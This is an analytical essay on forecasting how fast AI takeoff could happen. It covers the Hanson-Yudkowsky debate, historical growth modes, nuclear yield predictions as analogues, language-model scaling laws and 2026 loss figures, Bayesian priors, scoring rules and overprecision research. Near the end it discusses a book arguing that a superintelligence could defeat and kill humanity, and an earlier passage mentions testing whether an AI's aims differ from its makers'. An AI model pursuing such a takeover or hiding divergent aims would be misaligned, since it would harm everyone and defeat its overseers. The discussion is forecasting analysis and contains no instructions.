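In his reprinted exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's series by asking why the transitions had occurred, why they had been similar to each other, and whether the same causes were still operating. He thought an extrapolation that ignored these questions would be interesting, but that nobody should be surprised if it failed.

Hanson suggests in his paper that a faster mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In a 2008 article, he explains why machines that can do most human work might cause the next faster mode. Most inventions improve only a small part of the economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of American output. But wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap replacement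 for human labour would affect almost everything.

Hanson's causal argument is the kind Yudkowsky wanted, but it doesn't produce the speed-up of 60 to 250 times, which comes only from the historical series. Hanson estimated that being able to manufacture workers as needed could double or quadruple growth rates. He expected falling computer prices and more spending on computers to add to this, but didn't say by how much. He admitted that economists did not know precisely how or why the industrial revolution arose, and he could not say why the transitions should be similar.

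Hanson argued in his defence that other researchers had tested his ideas but not Yudkowsky's, so Yudkowsky had to show how untested ideas could justify such an unusual forecast. One of Hanson's test cases was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to taking over an industry. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed where human brains had succeeded mainly because the two differed in how quickly their output improved their own abilities.

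Hanson was right to prefer tested ideas, but the general record of growth theory does not show that this use of it is reliable. A fairer test is to apply his method to the last transition. If a forecaster in 1700 had had Hanson's figures, they could have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups and predicted a new doubling time of about four to six years. The actual doubling time has been fifteen to nineteen years. The forecast would have been about three to five times too fast, while extending the farming trend would have given a forecast about fifty times too slow. This result favours Hanson's method, but it is a single trial, and he chose the growth modes after seeing how history turned out.

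Three or four transitions can't show whether the next doubling time would be weeks or years, but they do show that growth sometimes speeds up many times over, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that it will stay near its present rate. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* similarly argues that even people who distrust every specific model should give some probability to growth speeding up greatly again, because they know it has done so before.

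Hanson also drew a qualitative conclusion from the series. Innovators' advantage over everyone else seemed to shrink with each transition, partly because information had become easier to share. Britain began the industrial revolution but did not end up far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". One reader replied that a company can keep an AI's code on its own server, whereas farming and industrial methods are hard to hide. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how large an advantage innovators would gain, and both made qualitative forecasts about it.

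### Later statements

Hanson has kept to the projection. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he expects a transition sometime in roughly the next century, with the economy doubling every month or faster within five years. That growth mode would last only a year or so before something else changed. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he names AI as the most likely cause, perhaps in the form of brain emulations (software copies of particular human brains). He expects the transition to take roughly a decade, which he argues is plenty of time for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal whether an AI's aims differ from its makers'. In 2008 he had said a few years at most. His reassurance about testing depends on the longer estimate, but no further transition had occurred in the meantime to justify it.

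Many economists do not expect such a dramatic change soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are already growing explosively but expect a long delay before this affects output. They consider growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline. At that rate an economy doubles every fourteen to eighteen years, which is still the pace of Hanson's industrial mode. Their forecast is hard to reconcile with Roodman's curve, and growth figures from the next few years will help decide between them. Those figures will be much less useful for testing Hanson's projection, because he expects growth to stay steady until shortly before the jump.

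## Calculating a first-time event from its parts

A forecaster without good past cases can still try the strong inside view, which means calculating an event from the behaviour of its parts. The first nuclear explosions are a harder test of this method than Yudkowsky's examples of a moon rocket and a computer chip, because scientists understood some of the parts well and others badly.

### The Trinity test

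On 16 July 1945, scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert. Earlier explosions were no guide to its size. The bomb released about ten thousand times as much energy as the conventional explosive packed around its core.

The scientists relied on measurements of the parts instead. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes how the laboratory's Theoretical Division calculated how neutrons spread through uranium and plutonium, how much metal would sustain a chain reaction, and how much of it would split before the bomb blew itself apart. People with desk calculators did the early work. Punched-card machines then simulated implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. The first simulation took three months and later ones about three weeks. The results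 led the laboratory to replace a hollow core, which might have collapsed unevenly, with a solid one.

The yield, or energy released, follows from a short formula that Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, set out for the plutonium:

yield = mass of plutonium × share that splits × 18.2 kilotons per kilogram

A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The core held about 6 kilograms of plutonium, which could not have yielded more than about 109 kilotons even if all of it had split. Predicting how much would split was the hard part. The Theoretical Division predicted a yield of 5 to 10 kilotons, which would mean that 5% to 9% of the plutonium split if all the energy came from the core.

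The scientists also ran a betting pool on the yield. Norman Ramsey bet on zero, the laboratory's director Robert Oppenheimer on 0.3 kilotons, George Kistiakowsky, who led the work on explosives, on 1.4, and Edward Teller on 45. Hans Bethe, the head of the Theoretical Division, chose 8. He later said he had followed a senior colleague's calculation over a junior colleague's, which gave 20. Isidor Rabi, who arrived last, won with 18, the only number left.

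The laboratory's first measurement was about 18 kilotons, and the official figure later became 21. Selby and colleagues at Los Alamos analysed thirteen samples of the glass that the explosion made from desert sand and estimated 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2. In *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) got only 9.1, give or take 4.5, which they consider close to what the plutonium core alone contributed; the uranium around it supplied the rest. But they relied on radioactive caesium, and Selby and colleagues had already warned that caesium doesn't condense from a fireball in the same way as plutonium, so estimates based on it vary widely from sample to sample. The 24.8 figure is probably more accurate, which would make the Theoretical Division's prediction two and a half to five times too low.

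That error would be large in engineering, but it is small for a forecast with no earlier case to draw on. The prediction also doesn't fit Yudkowsky's categories very well. The scientists couldn't predict every part precisely, as the strong inside view requires, but they predicted much more than "the explosion should be big".

How far they trusted their calculations varied from bomb to bomb. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, describes three designs, none of which anyone had ever set off:

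- **Little Boy** fired one piece of uranium at another. The laboratory had tested every component and thought a malfunction extremely unlikely, so the United States used it on Hiroshima without a full-scale test.
- **Thin Man** was to do the same with plutonium. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group measured how often one form of plutonium splits by itself, and the result meant that the bomb would go off before the pieces had come together. The laboratory cancelled it on the strength of that measurement.
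- **The implosion bomb** was the design for Trinity. Most of the scientists would not use it in combat untested. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, gave as one reason the "enormous step" from theory and partial experiments to a working device.

All three were equally new. What differed was how well the scientists understood the way the parts would work together.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

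The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to absorb neutrons and produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily and releases a great deal of energy. They had treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, but a fast enough neutron breaks it into helium, tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more tritium to burn than they had calculated.

The Castle Bravo prediction was too low by a factor of two to four, which made it slightly more accurate than the one for Trinity. People remember Castle Bravo as the failure because safety depended on the top of the predicted range being right. The case also shows that a range can allow for uncertainty about each reaction in the designers' model and still miss the effect of a reaction they left out.

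*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls this a model failure, because the designers understood the physics but applied it too narrowly. The paper distinguishes this from a failure of theory, such as Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he made before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the planet. A third possibility is a plain mistake in calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

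### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues were writing about disasters that experts consider almost impossible. When an expert calculates the probability of such an event, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the event if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose a report's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The first term is about one in a billion. The second is one thousandth times one thousandth, or one in a million. The reader should therefore put the chance of catastrophe at just over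 one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

Flaws of this kind occur in careful work. One safety analysis for a particle collider in New York State took about thirty steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only make that observation on a planet that had survived.

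Ord and colleagues say that correcting for the chance that an argument is unsound hardly matters for events that are not so improbable. That is true when the argument is very likely to be sound, but nobody could assume this about a model of AI takeoff. If a model gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, a forecaster who thinks the model has a 50% chance of being sound, and who would otherwise put the probability at 40%, gets a result of 25%.

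The 40% is hard to choose because it can't come from the model. The forecaster has to get it from another model, past cases or judgement. Ord and colleagues admit that in their main example, the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, people have very little idea what number to use. The formula still lets a forecaster combine a calculation and a loose judgement in one estimate, whereas Yudkowsky treated them as methods for different kinds of problem.

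### Scaling laws

Calculating takeoff the way Los Alamos calculated a yield would require laws for the parts of AI development. The best candidates are the scaling laws for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

Developers first train such a model to predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss measures its error. It is low when the model gave a high probability to whatever came next, and high when the model gave it a low one. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found a regular pattern in this error. As the podcast CoRecursive summarises it, loss falls as a power law in computing power, in the amount of data and in the number of adjustable values inside the model. For computing power *C*, a common form of the law is

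loss = *L* + *a* / *C*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *L* is a floor that no amount of computing power can get below, and researchers find *L*, *a* and *b* by fitting the curve to small models. In the 2020 work *b* was about 0.05 and there was no floor, so ten times as much computing power reduced the loss by about 11%.

Nobody derived this law from deeper principles, but that is not a serious objection to using it, since the scientists at Los Alamos also had to measure much of what went into their calculations. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had used such a curve to accurately predict the final loss of GPT-4, its leading model at the time. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, using a curve fitted to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

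The forecast worked partly because OpenAI had trained the small models by the same methods as the large one. A scaling law describes how a model improves with more computing power under a given training recipe, and the recipes keep changing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made computing power 12 times as effective, and better model designs 3.7 times as effective. Even a perfect scaling law for the 2019 recipe would not have predicted these gains. They came from research, which AI is supposed to speed up during takeoff.

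### The change of pace in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that AI companies use perplexity, another way of expressing loss, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct next fragment of text rose from about 37% to 47%.

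Two days later METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It plots the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code against the models' release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. The acceleration doesn't refute the laws, because they relate loss to computing power, while the METR plot relates loss to time. Loss can fall faster over time because a company found better methods or began to use much more computing power.

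In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) suggests that the jump came after OpenAI, having failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but considers it the leading explanation. If it is right, the jump reflects one company catching up after a delay. If AI systems did much of the research behind the jump, it looks more like an early stage of takeoff, and the loss figures alone can't show whether they did.

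Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the three people who proposed the formula above, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into fragments, which can affect the score, and it concedes that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the curve but doesn't rule it out.

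Whatever caused the jump, forecasts based on the past rate of decline in loss would have missed it. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about three to three and a half years at the old pace, and about five or six months at the new one.

### From loss to abilities

Pachocki's expectation includes a number for the loss but not for the abilities. Los Alamos could calculate a bomb's yield in kilotons from the amount of plutonium that split. Nobody has a similar rule for calculating what an AI can do from its loss.

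One reason is that pretraining is only the first stage. In the next, reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt tasks and strengthen whatever leads to success. Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, supports using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

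Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss also hardly changed over the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) notes that OpenAI's scores on a broad index of capabilities began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company released its first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed this acceleration.

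The measures of ability have their own problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress accelerated around the same time on three of four measures, but found no acceleration on the fourth, which allows a model five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Without reliable measures of both loss and abilities, people can't establish a law connecting them.

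Yudkowsky responded to Pachocki's graph, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is fair for the most important abilities, since nobody seems to have said in advance that groundbreaking mathematics would begin at a loss of about 0.76, but it is too strong as a general claim that abilities can't be calculated. In the same 2023 report, OpenAI described predicting GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with no more than a thousandth of its computing power, though it warned that some other abilities remained hard to predict. Forecasters do better with an ability that small models already have to some degree, because they can measure how it improves and extend the curve, which they can't do if small models fail at the task every time.

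### How much theory there is

The third step of Yudkowsky's argument was that no theory of an AI's parts lets anyone calculate how fast takeoff will go. Very little such theory existed in 2008. One part now has a good law, which relates loss to computing power for a fixed training method. Calculating the speed of takeoff would require at least two more laws, one relating loss and later training to abilities, and one relating those abilities to the speed of further research. It would also require predicting improvements in the training method. So the third step still holds for the kind of calculation used to plot a moon rocket's course.

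A numerical forecast is possible even when some of the parts are poorly understood. Los Alamos could reliably calculate the energy in a kilogram of plutonium but had only a rough idea of how much would split, and its forecast was within a factor of five. Takeoff is much harder to forecast, because the poorly understood parts are larger and nobody knows the equivalent of the 109-kiloton ceiling. A forecaster could still measure how much current AI speeds up research, as METR has tried to do at Anthropic, and use the result to estimate a wide range. The range would also have to allow for the possibility that the forecaster has left out a very important process, like the lithium-7 reaction.

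## How much evidence a precise prediction needs

A forecast with a wide range needs less evidence than one with a narrow range, and Yudkowsky relied on this to defend his own forecast. Hanson had tried to test Yudkowsky's theory of search processes against history. He took it to imply that growth rates rose most when natural selection began and when human culture began. He found little support for this, because humans, farming and industry all seemed to have raised growth by similar factors. In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky replied that his theory was about how quickly a process finds better designs, and that growth in numbers is a poor measure of this. For example, if a new kind of wolf hunted 20% better but used 10% more energy, the same supply of rabbits would support fewer wolves.

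Hanson said he hoped there were other data to connect Yudkowsky's theory to, because otherwise he couldn't imagine having much confidence in it. Yudkowsky answered that it depended on "how much stress" he wanted to put on his theoretical ideas. To predict that the next growth curve would be exponential, with bounds on its doubling time, he would need a close fit to the data. He would need much less for an easy question, such as whether anyone will find a fossil rabbit in rocks far older than the first mammals. He thought it was similarly easy to say whether AI would improve at just the rate that allows a smooth, gradual takeoff.

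### Bayes' rule in odds

Probability theory supports the general point. Bayes' rule shows how to revise the probability of a claim in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before counting the evidence, and it determines the starting odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Each factor of two in this ratio is one bit of evidence. A claim with a prior of 20% has odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false provides two bits and raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%.

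Any takeoff that lasts eight to nine months also lasts less than three years, so the narrower prediction can't be more probable than the broader one, whatever the evidence. The narrower prediction starts from a lower prior, so it needs a larger likelihood ratio to reach the same confidence.

### Two priors for the length of takeoff

Suppose a forecaster knows only that takeoff will last somewhere between a day and 100 years. The forecaster could spread the prior evenly over the logarithm of time. Every doubling is then equally probable, so one to two days gets the same probability as 50 to 100 years. The forecaster could also spread the prior evenly over years from 0 to 100, so that every year is equally probable. The table shows the likelihood ratio each claim needs to reach 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1.

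| Length of takeoff | Prior, even over log time | Ratio needed | Prior, even over years | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under three years | 67% | 4.5 (2.2 bits) | 3% | 291 (8.2 bits) |
| Six to twelve months | 6.6% | 127 (7.0 bits) | 0.5% | 1,791 (10.8 bits) |
| Eight to nine months | 1.1% | 794 (9.6 bits) | 0.08% | about 10,800 (13.4 bits) |

The 67% is the logarithm of three years in days (1,096) divided by the logarithm of 100 years in days (36,525). It gives odds of about 2 to 1, which have to rise by a factor of 4.5 to reach 9 to 1.

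Yudkowsky was right that more precise predictions need stronger evidence. On the logarithmic prior, naming the month takes evidence about 176 times as strong as saying "under three years" does. On the other prior, it takes evidence 37 times as strong.

But the choice of prior matters about as much as precision does. A forecaster who spreads the prior evenly over years needs more evidence for "under three years" than one with the logarithmic prior needs for "six to twelve months". Before seeing any evidence, the forecaster with the even prior is also 90% confident that takeoff will last more than ten years. "Slow" and "fast" are equally vague forecasts, so vagueness alone doesn't make either one safer. The choice of prior also affects Yudkowsky's easy question about gradual takeoff, because gradual takeoffs occupy a narrow part of the range when it is measured in doublings but nearly all of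 it when it is measured in years.

The logarithmic prior seems the better of the two for someone who doesn't know whether takeoff will take days or decades. Spreading the prior evenly over years gives only a 1% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, which is a strong opinion for someone so uncertain. However, the logarithmic prior depends on where the range starts. If the shortest possible takeoff is one minute, a takeoff under three years has a prior probability of 80% and needs a likelihood ratio of only 2.2. If the shortest is one month, the prior probability is 51% and the ratio needed is 8.8. Someone with this kind of uncertainty can therefore become confident of a takeoff under three years on modest evidence. Someone who starts from the centuries or millennia that past economic transitions took may need more.

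A loose forecast needs less historical evidence than a precise one, but it still needs some, so Hanson could reasonably ask what supported Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky told Hanson that his own theory had many unknown parameters and that it was hard to work out what it implied for the fossil record. A theory that would fit many different histories about equally well gets almost no support from the one that happened.

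A narrow claim also needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose a forecaster finds a conclusive argument that takeoff will last less than three years, but the argument doesn't favor any length below that over another. On the logarithmic prior, the probability of "six to twelve months" rises from 6.6% to 9.9% and stays there, however many more arguments of this kind the forecaster collects. To raise it further, the forecaster needs evidence that is more probable for a nine-month takeoff than for a nine-day one, such as a measurement of how fast AI research is speeding up. General reasons to expect a fast takeoff can't provide this, so Yudkowsky was right not to draw a date or a doubling time from them.

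### What a vague theory gives up

A vague theory gains less support from a correct prediction than a precise one does, as Yudkowsky's own writing on probability shows. In *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, he imagines checking the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts. A precise theory gives a 90% chance to 51. A vague theory gives a 90% chance to the fifties as a whole, or 9% to each number from 50 to 59. If the price ends in 51, both theories have predicted correctly, but the odds shift towards the precise one by a factor of ten because it made that result ten times as probable.

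People shouldn't always prefer precise theories, though. There are a hundred possible theories that name a single number and ten that name a group of ten numbers. If the two kinds are equally probable overall, each precise theory starts with a tenth of the probability of each vague one. One price ending in 51 makes the theory that names 51 as probable as the theory whose group includes it, and a second makes it ten times as probable. If the prices end in 52, 51 and 58 instead, they favor the vague theory by a factor of nearly 800.

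A precise theory of takeoff gets the full prior penalty for precision, but there may be only one takeoff to test it against. It can build up more support than vaguer theories only through its other predictions, such as how much AI speeds up research in the years before takeoff. A theory that predicts only that things will speed up would gain little support from these observations, because many different results would fit it.

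### Wide forecasts and the logarithmic score

A forecaster with little evidence can't justify a narrow range but can still give numbers. The logarithmic prior in the table, for example, is a quantitative forecast that needs no evidence beyond the two limits. Someone who gives a precise figure also isn't necessarily claiming to know it precisely, as Lewis (2023) points out about probabilities such as 12% in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*.

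Yudkowsky could reply that one prior gave "under three years" a 67% probability and the other gave it 3%, so either number would mostly reflect how the forecaster chose to describe ignorance. This is a fair objection to trusting the number, but it applies equally to trusting the word "fast", since anyone who says that support for a fast takeoff is lopsided has compared the same two possibilities without writing the comparison down.

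A scoring rule measures how good a wide forecast is. The simplest rule would pay forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to the actual outcome, but this rewards exaggeration. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a light flashes red 60% of the time, blue 20% and green 20%. A player who splits a dollar in those proportions collects 44 cents on average, while one who puts it all on red collects 60 cents.

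The logarithmic score removes this incentive because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. In base 2, this is the negative of the number of bits of surprise, so a forecaster who gave the outcome 50% scores −1, and one who called it impossible scores minus infinity. The total is the same whether someone scores a series of events one at a time or as a single combined event. For example, a forecaster who gives 60% to green on the first flash and then 25% to blue on the second has given 15% to the pair, and the logarithm of 15% is the sum of the logarithms of 60% and 25%.

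The next table compares two invented forecasts of how long takeoff will last. One forecaster is nearly sure of a particular range, and the other spreads the probability widely.

| Actual length | Narrow forecast | Score | Wide forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a month | 2.5% | −5.3 | 10% | −3.3 |
| One month to a year | 90% | −0.2 | 25% | −2.0 |
| One to three years | 2.5% | −5.3 | 30% | −1.7 |
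| Three to ten years | 2.5% | −5.3 | 20% | −2.3 |
| Over ten years | 2.5% | −5.3 | 15% | −2.7 |

If takeoff lasts six months, the narrow forecaster wins by 1.8 bits. With any other result, the wide forecaster wins by 2.0 to 3.6 bits. A person who knew nothing and gave 20% to each row would always score −2.3. Over many such questions, the narrow forecaster would have to be right at least 58% of the time to match that person. Someone who claims 90% confidence but is right half the time would therefore score worse than someone who knows nothing and spreads the probability evenly.

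A forecaster who says only that takeoff will be fast can't receive a logarithmic score, because the score is calculated from a probability. This avoids a bad score, but nobody can learn from the outcome how good the forecast was.

### The precision people choose

In experiments, people asked to give a range usually make it much too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. Moore and Healy report in a review that when people give ranges they are 90% sure of, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

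Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked three groups of about 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. One group answered as if talking to a friend, choosing how coarse an answer to give, such as a year, a decade or a century. Their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time. Another group gave ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of, which contained the truth 43% of the time. The last group gave a best guess with a margin of error, and their ranges contained the truth 45% of the time. The ranges people were supposed to be 95% sure of were not significantly wider than the ones given as if to a friend.

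The typical person in the 95% group would have had to make their ranges 17 times as wide to contain the truth 95% of the time. Someone who put the US population at 200 to 260 million would have had to say between zero and 740 million.

Knowing the subject doesn't reliably make people's ranges more accurate. Yaniv and Foster cite a study of business managers whose 90% ranges for quantities in their own industries contained the true value between 38% and 58% of the time. People also don't adjust their ranges much to the level of confidence they are asked for. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of this research, describes software developers who gave equally wide ranges for how long tasks would take whether researchers asked for 50%, 75% or 90% confidence. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, people's 90% ranges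 contained the true value only 30% to 35% of the time.

One explanation is that people want their answers to be useful. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates made by others. For the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, they gave people two estimates, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and the correct answer, 159. Ninety percent preferred "140 to 150", although only the wider range contained the answer. Their choice was fairly reasonable, because the middle of the narrow range was 14 away from the truth and the middle of the wide one was 16 away. People accepted a small error in exchange for a more informative answer.

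The same motive affects people who give the answers, especially when they know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to be and found that they often gave answers too precise for their own level of confidence. When people know very little, any answer coarse enough for them to be confident in is too coarse to be useful, so they have to give up one or the other. Many answered "don't know" when the researchers allowed it. Yudkowsky's refusal to give numbers for takeoff resembles that response, and the experiments suggest it is better than inventing a narrow range. An honest wide range also avoids false precision, and it tells people more than a refusal does.

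The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that narrow ranges may not show overconfidence. Someone who names the favourite when asked who will win an election isn't claiming to be sure, and someone who gives a narrow range may likewise be reasonably trading some accuracy for usefulness. Even if this is right, a "90% range" for the length of takeoff can't be taken at face value, because the forecaster may not have chosen its width with 90% in mind.

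*Wide of the Mark*, however, found that people spread their probabilities too widely when judging chance events whose true probabilities were known. People may therefore spread them too narrowly mainly when they have to rely on their own knowledge, as they do with takeoff.

Asking for full distributions instead of ranges doesn't necessarily fix overconfidence either. Earlier research had found that people became less overconfident when they divided 100% among all the possible outcomes. Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people were giving every outcome some probability merely because it was listed. In ten preregistered studies, they had people make a best guess about a football game or about other people's preferences, and asked some of them to fill in a distribution. Everyone then rated their confidence in the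 guess in the same way, and in one study they could bet money on it. Filling in a distribution usually made people more confident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. This may not apply to AI forecasters, but it is a reason to doubt that a takeoff distribution reflects a forecaster's real uncertainty merely because it has long tails.

Language models also give ranges that are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that models' 99% ranges contained the true answer 65% of the time on a set of estimation questions. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models' 95% ranges contained the true answer only 9% to 44% of the time, and longer reasoning did not significantly improve this. In both studies, measuring how far the models had missed and widening their ranges to match corrected most of the error.

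The same correction should work for people, because Yaniv and Foster found that people usually made larger errors on the questions where they gave wider ranges. The correlation between range width and error across one person's answers averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the group. Someone who placed an event within a particular decade was rarely wrong by a century. But working out how much to widen a forecaster's ranges takes many similar questions with known answers. Nobody has a set of past takeoffs to use, and a factor that works for estimates of mountain heights may be far too small for estimates of the length of takeoff.

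### Easy and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain more fully when loose forecasts are safe. They argue that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and they distinguish "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". Quirk quotes their main examples in a review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up, so anyone can predict that a particular ticket will lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will be ten minutes later, but the cube will almost certainly have melted, because nearly all the paths the molecules could take end with the ice melted.

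If you toss 1,000 fair coins, the chance of any exact sequence of heads and tails is about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>, but the chance of getting between 450 and 550 heads is more than 99%. Each toss is unpredictable, but the tosses don't affect one another, so runs of heads and runs of tails mostly cancel out. If a hidden magnet pulled every coin the same way, they would no longer cancel out, and the total would be about as uncertain as the strength of the magnet.

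The ice cube is therefore easy to predict for two reasons. No hidden influence pushes all its molecules the same way, and physics provides a way to count the paths the molecules could take. A forecast of how long takeoff will last may lack both advantages. A single unknown, such as how much each improvement in AI helps with finding the next one, could speed up or slow down the whole takeoff. Forecasters also have no agreed way to count the possible takeoffs, and the two priors above put the share lasting under three years at 67% and 3%. A forecaster can predict an outcome easily without knowing exactly how it will come about, but needs some idea of how likely the different possibilities are.

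Quirk likes the distinction but objects that the comparison with physics implies nearly as much confidence as we have in a natural law. The review lists the passages where Yudkowsky and Soares use the phrase "easy call", and none of those calls is about how fast takeoff will be. Quirk accepts that artificial minds will eventually far exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would not serve the people who built it. Quirk still thinks nobody should build it, whether the chance of disaster is 10% or 90%.

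Quirk's doubts suggest that a forecast's wording can be a poor guide to how broad it is. "Superintelligence could defeat humanity" is broad, because there are many ways to win and only one has to work. "Superintelligence will kill everyone" also leaves the method open, but it requires several other things to be true, including that the AI has the power to do it and decides to use it. If a conclusion depends on four steps, each 90% probable given the ones before it, its probability is only about 66%. The book also tells a detailed story of how an AI might take over, and Quirk worries that readers who find fault with the story will think they have refuted the main argument. They would be mistaken, because the story is one narrow case within a much wider claim.

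Yudkowsky and Soares admit that easy calls can fail, citing Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her. They also cite calls that came true, such as a 1975 prediction that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. But they chose these examples knowing the outcomes, so the examples can't show how often a call that seems easy is correct. Measuring that requires predictions written down beforehand. The 2008 debate contains some about matters other than takeoff itself. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a critic's attempt to score these predictions, concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, though the size of his lead depends on how one weights the topics.

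## The argument that takeoff will be fast in human terms

In late 2008, Yudkowsky gave three arguments that takeoff will be fast. First, engineers who worked much faster would advance technology much faster. Second, an AI that does AI research would improve its own ability to make further improvements. Third, computers run on a different timescale from people, so it would be a coincidence if takeoff happened at a pace people find comfortable.

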